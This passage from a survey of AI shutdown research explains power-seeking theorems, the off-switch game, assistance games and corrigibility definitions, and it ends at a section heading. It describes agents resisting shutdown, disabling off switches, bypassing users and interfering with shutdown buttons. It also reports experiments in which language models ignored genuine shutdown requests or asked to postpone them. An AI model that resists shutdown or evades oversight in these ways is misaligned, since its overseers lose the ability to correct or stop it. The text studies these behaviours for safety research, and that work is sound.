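where E is the average over the reward functions that the modeller considers possible, each weighted by its probability. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

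If each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets the same reward there forever and that reward averages 1/2. From room A, the agent can settle in whichever of three rooms has the highest reward, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4.

These figures depend on which goals the modeller averages over. If every goal rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on this choice, so they defined "most" precisely. The permutations of a reward function are all the ways of assigning its rewards to different states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations satisfy the comparison as satisfy the reverse.

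They then proved two main theorems, both of which hold at every discount rate.

- States with more options tend to have more power. If everything an agent can do from state t has a counterpart among the things it can do from state s, once someone relabels the states, then s has at least as much power as t for most reward functions.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. If action a leads to a region that contains a relabelled copy of the region behind action b, and the agent has no other way into either region, then a is optimal at least as often as b for most reward functions.

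The proof takes any reward function for which going left is strictly better and swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and room A, which makes going right better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left.

With a patient agent the imbalance is larger, because any of the three rooms can take part in the swap. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the shutdown state and the three rooms. An agent that discounts very little goes to the state with reward 4, because it will spend nearly all its time there. That state is shutdown in 6 of the 24 assignments, so shutdown is best for one goal in four. With a hundred rooms it would be best for one goal in 101. An agent that cares only about the next step compares shutdown with room A alone, so shutdown is best for half of the goals.

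Exact copies are rare in larger environments, so Turner and colleagues also proved a version for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For these agents, only the situations they can stay in indefinitely matter. The researchers applied this version to the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of these lasting situations by going elsewhere. Not going left is best under most reward functions, although most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

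The definition of power does not by itself imply that most goals reward gaining it. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal two times in three, so for most goals in that environment, the best action leads to the state with less power.

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They cautioned that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, but in the same discussion they wrote that agents maximising average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could.

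### From all goals to trained goals

Turner and others drew stronger conclusions. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), he wrote that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". He put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent unless the field changed course, though he referred readers elsewhere for the full case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, argues in three steps that misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power. The first step is "Many goals incentivize power-seeking", and the theorems would give it a mathematical basis if they applied to systems that people train.

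*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the requirement that the agent be optimal. The swap requires only a way of making decisions that somebody can redirect by changing a setting, such as the reward function, and many imperfect procedures have this property.

Training narrows the set of goals a system might have, because it rules out those under which the trained behaviour would be a mistake. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the result still holds for the remaining goals. They define a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both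 fit that training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent has never seen the fork or anything beyond it. Training does not constrain the rewards there, so any permutation of them gives another goal that fits the training equally well, and the swap works as before. If the agent can reach n states that it can visit again and again, and it discounts future reward little enough, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training. The fork has three such rooms, so the share is at least three in four.

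Krakovna and Kramar also differ from Turner and colleagues in giving the reward for shutdown only once, not for ever, which makes the agent less likely to choose shutdown. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the agent would never choose it, because about a hundred visits to a room worth 3 add up to more than a single reward of 4. Among goals that reward only one state, shutdown gets its full share of one in four. The model also excludes negative rewards. If a goal gave negative rewards at every step, the agent could end them by shutting down.

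To turn a share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list this as a simplifying assumption and ask others to investigate it. CoinRun is evidence against the assumption. The compatible set includes reward functions that agree with training but assign arbitrary values to every new position, and an agent with one of those might well wander or stand still on an unfamiliar level. The real agent ran to the end, wrongly continuing a habit from training. If other systems make mistakes of this kind, their response to a new chance of avoiding shutdown depends on what training rewarded in similar situations, and the true probability could be well above or below three in four.

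Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent cannot reach any state seen in training from the new state. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that encountered shutdown during training, or one that recognises its surroundings after the fork.

### Whether the count supports the fear

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but disputes what people infer from them. He argues that many agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help with many goals. Agents that do pursue some power also won't necessarily pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the argument for catastrophe requires. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

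Turner and colleagues' results are about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad says that such results support the argument for catastrophe by countering the claim that we could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over, but that they give no reason to think the machine would try. To connect avoiding shutdown with conquest, Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad is right about this gap, but an agent that resists shutdown can be dangerous without any plan for conquest. If the theorems did apply to real systems, mistakes in early designs would be hard to correct.

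Thorstad also uses the counting method to reach the opposite result. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large region of connected states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. Suppose the left branch of the fork leads to a Dreamland of nine states. The agent now has twelve places to settle, nine of them in Dreamland. If their rewards are interchangeable and the agent is patient, Dreamland is best for three goals in four, whereas shutdown was best for one in four. With 297 states, Dreamland would be best for 99 per cent of goals.

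If defenders of the theorems accept this, giving every agent a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the threat. They could reply that a capable agent would notice that the nine rooms are much the same and value them alike, so the nine count as one and the share falls back to one in four. This is plausible, since an agent that wants diamonds has no use for any of the ways to count sheep. But the reply relies on knowing what kinds of goals agents are likely to have, and counting permutations was meant to avoid the need for that knowledge. The three rooms on the right might also be alike in every respect that the agent cares about. The fraction therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, which the theorems don't determine.

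Thorstad's most damaging objection is that permutations of an agent's values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Turner and colleagues' model does not describe how agents acquire values. An agent that values shutdown at 4 and the rooms at 3, 2 and 1 will shut itself down, because it acts on the values it has, even though it would not do so under 18 of the 24 permutations. Thorstad also gives the example of his own values, which put helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those two numbers swapped is possible, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most permutations favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

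Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that their use of "most" counts every permutation equally, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad's examples of training gone wrong also support the objection. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then deforested environments where they weren't. These goals are close to the intended ones, not random permutations of them, though the deforestation shows that pursuing a slightly wrong goal can still do damage.

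Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that a superintelligent agent would reliably learn to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can identify the right answer, but in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models' stated preferences barely affected the work they did. Experiments that give a model a real opportunity to interfere with its own shutdown are a better test of how it would act.

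Thorstad concludes that nobody can derive dangerous power-seeking from almost no assumptions about the agent, and this conclusion does not depend on that optimism. Anyone who makes the argument has to say how the system works, how it learns, how its training went and what "power" means. By Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent that puts itself in a better position to save the whales is seeking power. Thorstad adds that governments have begun to act on such fears, so the argument for them should be correspondingly strong.

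### What follows from random goals

Even if an AI system's goals were random, the system might not behave as Bostrom expected. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested this with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, with randomly sampled desires. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he lets Sia care about how she reaches a result as well as the result itself. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he doesn't pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the money.

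In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If her desire for each possible world follows the same bell curve, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to √(ΣP(W)²), where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This quantity is 1 for an act with only one possible result and about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He sees no link between this bias and Bostrom's list, since an agent that improves its own mind may well leave more to chance.

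One-off decisions are a poor test of the thesis, because the point of gaining resources or staying alive is to be better placed later. When Gallow considered a series of decisions, he found two further tendencies. One is that Sia tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she will later choose between prizes a and b, and a change to her desires would make her choose a. If she keeps her present desires, she can take whichever prize she now prefers, so she is more likely than not to keep them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the general claim, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

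Sia also tends to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others on later days. She takes today's only if she prefers it to all the others, which happens one time in five. This is the same pattern as the fork, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. If Sia commits to a complete plan at the start, she will probably play, because roulette may lead to many further decisions and the safe option leads to none. Gallow calls Bostrom's thesis "mostly false", with some grains of truth.

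*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is partly a reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that most goals reward gaining power, and that it is worth stating precisely. The agent in his model moves through a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome, so he needs neither discounting nor rewards at each step. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts the money-pump argument for this. Each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes, and a position gives the agent more power if the agent can bring about a larger set of lotteries from there.

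The result then depends on what "larger" means. If position s offers every lottery that position t offers, and some others too, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose s. If s extends t's set of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will choose s. These two results are much less vulnerable to Thorstad's objections because they do not involve relabelling. The second holds for an agent's actual goals, not just for most permutations of them. Adding more sheep-counting to Dreamland does not strengthen the objections either, because Dreamland would still lack the lotteries available outside.

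At the fork, the simpler result applies only if an agent that goes right can still shut itself down later. Staying on then offers everything that shutdown offers, plus the three rooms. Tarsney's argument for survival is roughly the same. He supposes that an agent that stays alive could do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened without it. But he concedes that clear cases like this are rare, since nearly every real choice closes some possibilities and opens others.

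To cover more cases, Tarsney allows relabelling, as Turner and colleagues did, but this weakens the results. If s offers only a relabelled copy of what t offers, plus something more, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose s as t, but not necessarily more likely. He also proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with all outcomes but one prefers to rule out the bad one, which gives an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares about a single outcome prefers to raise its chance, which gives 1/2 rather than 1/3. The agents prefer different options, so no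 ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. It would want such power under nearly any goal, unless it can already expect a very good result or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney thinks the thesis may tell us relatively little about a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky. One agent's power also doesn't always limit another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another proposed, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

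Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he thinks it is unclear whether giving them good goals will be hard. He rightly points out that an even chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so the argument does not have to show that catastrophe is likely. But his results do not show how the chance of power-seeking in an agent with random goals relates to the chance in a trained one.

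### Turner's later view

Turner had doubts about the approach early on. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for the properties we want from an advanced AI agent. He later said that the 2021 paper makes a serious mistake by treating reward as the thing that a trained agent optimises. In training, reward is a signal that changes the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not learn to pursue it. Krakovna and Kramar give the same reason for not applying the original theorems directly to trained agents. Turner added disclaimers to the paper and said that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. He was also reluctant to publicise the sequel with Tadepalli, although he considers it more realistic, because he feared it would encourage misguided worries about utility maximisation.

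By 2024 he had turned against much of the wider case for AI risk. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), he wrote that he thought most arguments for doom were wrong and many of the classic ones were vague analogies and intuitions about evolution. Later that year he said he was no longer pessimistic about technical alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from people misusing AI.

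Turner still likes the theorems and thinks they are informative about agents that choose by results, such as how many diamonds a decision will produce. But he no longer assumes that an optimal policy is a good model of a trained system, which was the assumption connecting the theorems to trained systems.

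## The off-switch game and the value of uncertainty about human wishes

The power-seeking theorems describe an agent that knows its reward function and avoids shutdown because being off ends the rewards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that a robot can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is trying to satisfy a person's wishes and isn't sure what they are. This seemed to offer a way round Omohundro's argument without giving up expected utility maximization.

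### The game

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options.

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. The human gets U.
- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

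The robot and the human share one payoff, which is the human's. A perfectly rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The expected utility of waiting is therefore E[max(U, 0)], while acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its expected value is never less than E[U] or 0, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

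Suppose a household robot could clear out the attic. With probability 0.8 its owner would be glad, which is worth +10. With probability 0.2 the boxes contain something she treasures, and clearing them out is worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot asks first, she stops it in the bad case, so asking has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

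The robot gains only because her decision depends on what is in the boxes. If the robot instead exposed itself to a power cut that would stop it at random with probability p, its expected payoff would be 4(1 − p), which is never more than 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point using lightning as the example. They also note that an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can replace its uncertainty about the reward with the average reward and behave exactly as before. This no longer holds once the agent can learn more about the reward, as it can from a human with an off switch.

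People make mistakes, and if the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which beats acting only if e is below one third. More generally, let G be the amount the good cases add to the action's expected utility (here 8) and L the amount the bad cases subtract (here 4). If G is larger than L, the robot waits only if e is below L/(G + L). A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 has L = 0. It gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by waiting, so it never gains by waiting. A robot that is 99 per cent sure, and gives the −20 case the remaining 1 per cent, waits only if its owner errs less than about 2 per cent of the time.

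A fixed error rate is crude, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She approves the robot's action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random decisions. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is σ²S − |μ|C. Here S is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with U, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as her decisions become less informative. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it is quite sure what it should do and he is a poor judge of driving.

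### From a game to a way of building AI

Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the game, made it part of a larger programme at his Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list the programme's three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers call a model of this kind an assistance game, and the off-switch game is a very short example. In an assistance game, the human and the machine share a reward function that only the human knows, and the machine has to infer it from what she does.

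A machine that is uncertain about its objective would let people correct it, so designers wouldn't have to write down a correct objective, which seems hopeless for anything as complicated as human wishes. But the published version of *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) warns that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so designers can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible.

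*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, points out that the off-switch result presupposes an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. Such an AI would also need to be uncertain about the right things, and the human would need to know enough to judge its proposals.

### Errors in the robot's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests the argument with a robot whose programmers may have made a mistake. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases the programmers have got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates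 the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

The faulty robot is uncertain about its objective, as the theorem requires, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other games cannot make up for this loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot also assigns a higher value to carrying on than to stopping.

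Carey then supposed that the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else, which yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This strategy fails if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work. The programmers could promise the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing. It would then accept shutdown if taking that route reduced its reward at all, but would take the route if doing so increased its reward even slightly.

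One reply is that refusing an order can be good. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli and three of the researchers behind the off-switch game, who argued that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can serve them better than one that does what they say. As a safeguard, they proposed that the robot obey for a trial period and keep obeying if its model predicts the human's orders badly. Carey answered with the example of a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The human always orders the good action, so the robot's predictions look perfect. After the trial it does the bad action for ever, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

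Milli's argument is sound for a robot with a good model, but people mostly use an off switch when they suspect the model is bad. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thought this could be done within an assistance game but did not show how.

### When the robot has learned enough

MIRI's main objection was that this kind of deference is temporary. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. This AI has a reason to ask people about colours but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

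In the attic example, the robot waits because of L, the harm it might do by acting. As it watches its owner and becomes surer of what she wants, L shrinks towards 0, and so does the rate of owner error it will tolerate. The robot may also have better ways to learn what she wants than asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If the owner errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 8 − 1.2 = 6.8, while disabling the switch, finding out for certain what she treasures and then deciding alone is worth 8.

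Defenders reply that a robot that has learned the right answer no longer needs supervision, and one that hasn't should still be uncertain. That is true if the robot initially gave the right answer some probability. Otherwise, more evidence makes it confident in a wrong answer, which is Carey's problem again. The critics wanted corrigibility as a fallback in case a robot learned the wrong values, and uncertainty doesn't provide that fallback.

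A robot can reach this point without years of learning. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. At one point the human can place a block on the side or on top. If she wants A, only the side makes sense, and if she wants B, either works equally well. Suppose she wants A, the robot starts with a 30 per cent belief in A, and she places the block on the side. By Bayes' rule the robot's belief in A rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46 per cent. This is still less than half, so the robot completes B. It would also have completed B if she had placed the block on top, so neither move gets her the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it, and so reads the side block as a deliberate signal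 for A. They prove that this works for a special class of games in which one move can settle the goal.

### Agents that would rather not ask

The theorem also relies on assumptions about how a machine reasons. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, compares it with I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good's proof covers an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. It may not cover an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, because such an agent is more concerned about misleading evidence. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, and an agent that gives some probability to its own updating errors can rationally turn down free information.

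This objection is weaker against the original game than it seems. If the human is perfectly rational and their decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as acting for every possible value of U, and even a very cautious agent can accept that argument. Neth recognises that aversion to information matters when the robot hears the answer and must then decide for itself what to do.

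His other objection is that people send misleading signals, because they misspeak, lie and deceive themselves about what they want. Suppose Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, a gain of 0.5. A wrong answer lowers the expected value by 41, from 40.5 to −0.5, so Rob asks only if the chance of one is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. At any error rate above zero, Rob will stop asking if sufficiently confident that the booking is good for Alice.

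Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error weakens the machine's incentive to defer to people. Neth works out what this means for the promise of a guarantee. Whether Rob's refusal to ask is sensible depends on whether its starting probabilities were sensible, and specifying those for human wishes is presumably as hard as specifying the wishes themselves, which the game was supposed to spare designers from doing. A mistaken hotel booking can be cancelled, but Neth also imagines a confident machine that stops climate change in a way that permanently turns the sky orange. He concludes that anyone seeking a proof must choose between strong assumptions, which may not fit real machines, and weak ones, which don't prove much.

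### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In all these examples, the human knows everything relevant about the action except, sometimes, what she herself wants. In 2025, Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, but kept a perfectly rational human and a perfectly helpful assistant. They proved that the assistant may still bypass the off switch.

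In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant can see which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it gives these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
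|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 would get an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 by saying yes, so she says no. With version 2.0 she would get (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and gets 0, and accepts on version 2.0 and gets 5, for an average of 2.5. The overall expected payoff is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues proved that no other pair of strategies does better. The improvement comes partly because the user can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

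The obvious fix is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has written. She could then run the code only when it matches her system, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant would never need to bypass her. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant able to report everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, raising that limit can make it defer less. Giving the user more information can also make it defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When she knows the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

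Garber and colleagues worry even about an assistant that bypasses its user only when this is best for her, because the payoffs in a model may leave out part of what she cares about. Bypassing her could then be a mistake that she has no chance to catch. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice. Their model also assumes that asking the user does not lower her payoff, and Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had already shown that the original result requires this assumption. In the attic example, a robot with a perfectly rational owner would stop asking if each question lowered her payoff by more than 4.

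### Ranking obedience above the task

Two proposals from 2025 no longer rely on uncertainty alone. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. wait for human approval;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. send only true messages;
4. avoid actions that close off future options;
5. do the task.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. Waiting scores +1 on the top objective, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1, so waiting adds 2α₁ more to the sum. By not waiting, the assistant might gain up to 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on caution and 2Bα₅ on the task, where B is the largest possible size of a task payoff. Nayebi therefore requires α₁ to be greater than α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, so that gains on the lower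 objectives cannot outweigh the loss from skipping approval. Similar gaps between the weights protect truthfulness and caution.

Nayebi proved that with these gaps the best policy in a single round is always to wait, whatever each side knows and however irrational the human is. In the file example, the assistant would ask about legacy code too. If it could not describe the code, the expected payoff would fall from 1.75 to 1, but Nayebi's assistant can describe it in a message. The drawback is that the human has to approve every action.

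He also proved versions for an assistant whose five scores are learned approximations. In a single round, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the total error. If the error is small enough, shutdown does no harm on average, and the human switches the assistant off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, then she is no worse off on average. The theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories, but tests can measure the error only on the histories they cover. A sign error like Carey's in the top score would be too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

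The version for many rounds requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for caution is at most α₄, and M is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which would make the agent too impatient to be useful for long tasks. In the same paper, Nayebi proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules.

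Benavoli and colleagues changed the theory of preferences instead. In their version of the assistance game, the robot learns what a human wants from her choices between options. If she must choose between two options she cannot compare, like the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot interprets this as human error, and a higher error rate weakens its reason to defer. They conclude that the robot's model must allow for incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't mistake her indecision for error.

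Their other proposal concerns how much an instruction to shut down should count. If obeying it has an ordinary utility of, say, 100, a task worth 101 outweighs it. Even if obeying is given a higher utility, a more valuable task can still outweigh it, because ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough of a small good always adds up to more than a large one. Benavoli and colleagues use non-Archimedean utilities, under which the robot compares options first by obedience to the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. This avoids a conflict that Thornley proved between being useful and accepting shutdown. Nayebi gets much the same effect with ordinary utilities, but only by limiting how much the task can be worth.

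Giving strict priority to obeying shutdown instructions violates continuity, the axiom an agent can violate without becoming vulnerable to a money pump. But the rule has a practical drawback. A robot that followed it exactly would abandon any task, however valuable, to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a shutdown instruction.

### Evidence from trained systems

Researchers have trained assistants on assistance games, but mostly to see whether the assistants are useful. These games are computationally hard to solve because an optimal assistant has to plan over everything it might come to believe about its user. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Human players needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents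 via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to conversation. Its assistant, tested with a language model as the user, weighs the value of information when deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. This reasoning is close to that in the off-switch game, but a direct test would also give the assistant a way to bypass its user, and vary how sure it was of her wishes and how often she was wrong.

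Shutdown experiments have used general-purpose language models, which have no stated probabilities for what their users want. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and gave seven models a tool to check whether each request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. In smaller sets of runs without the tool, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in 23 per cent of cases on the second benchmark, compared with 0 per cent with the tool.

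The off-switch game would predict that difference, since a robot has more reason to defer when the signal is more reliable, though a model could behave this way without calculating anything. Even so, 60.8 per cent of the failures in the developer sessions came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. One model, Kimi K3, confirmed a scheduled shutdown during a benchmark task and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted its finished fix.

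## Theorems about agents that accept being shut down

The robot in the off-switch game defers to its owner because she knows something it doesn't. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already looked for an agent that would accept correction even if its goals were wrong. They doubted that making the agent uncertain would be enough. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but left unsure what satisfies them, would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

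They called an agent corrigible if it meets at least four criteria:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

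Soares and colleagues thought penalties for bad behaviour were no better than uncertainty. An agent that loses points for deceiving its programmers may still gain by misleading them, so it has a reason to look for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent that had no reason to resist.

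Researchers reduced correction to a single shutdown button so that the question would be small enough for proofs. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, does not interfere with the button, and is otherwise competent. Causing the button to be pressed also counts as interference, because an agent that prefers to be off might do harm to get somebody to turn it off.

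Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 2, and expects its operators to press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it interferes to cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. It gains 3.2, so it will interfere as long as doing so uses up less than 3.2 in utility. Programmers could raise the value of shutdown, but if they set it to 15, the agent would gain by getting itself switched off. The agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed only if it values shutdown at exactly 10, the same as staying on.

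### Compensating the agent for shutdown

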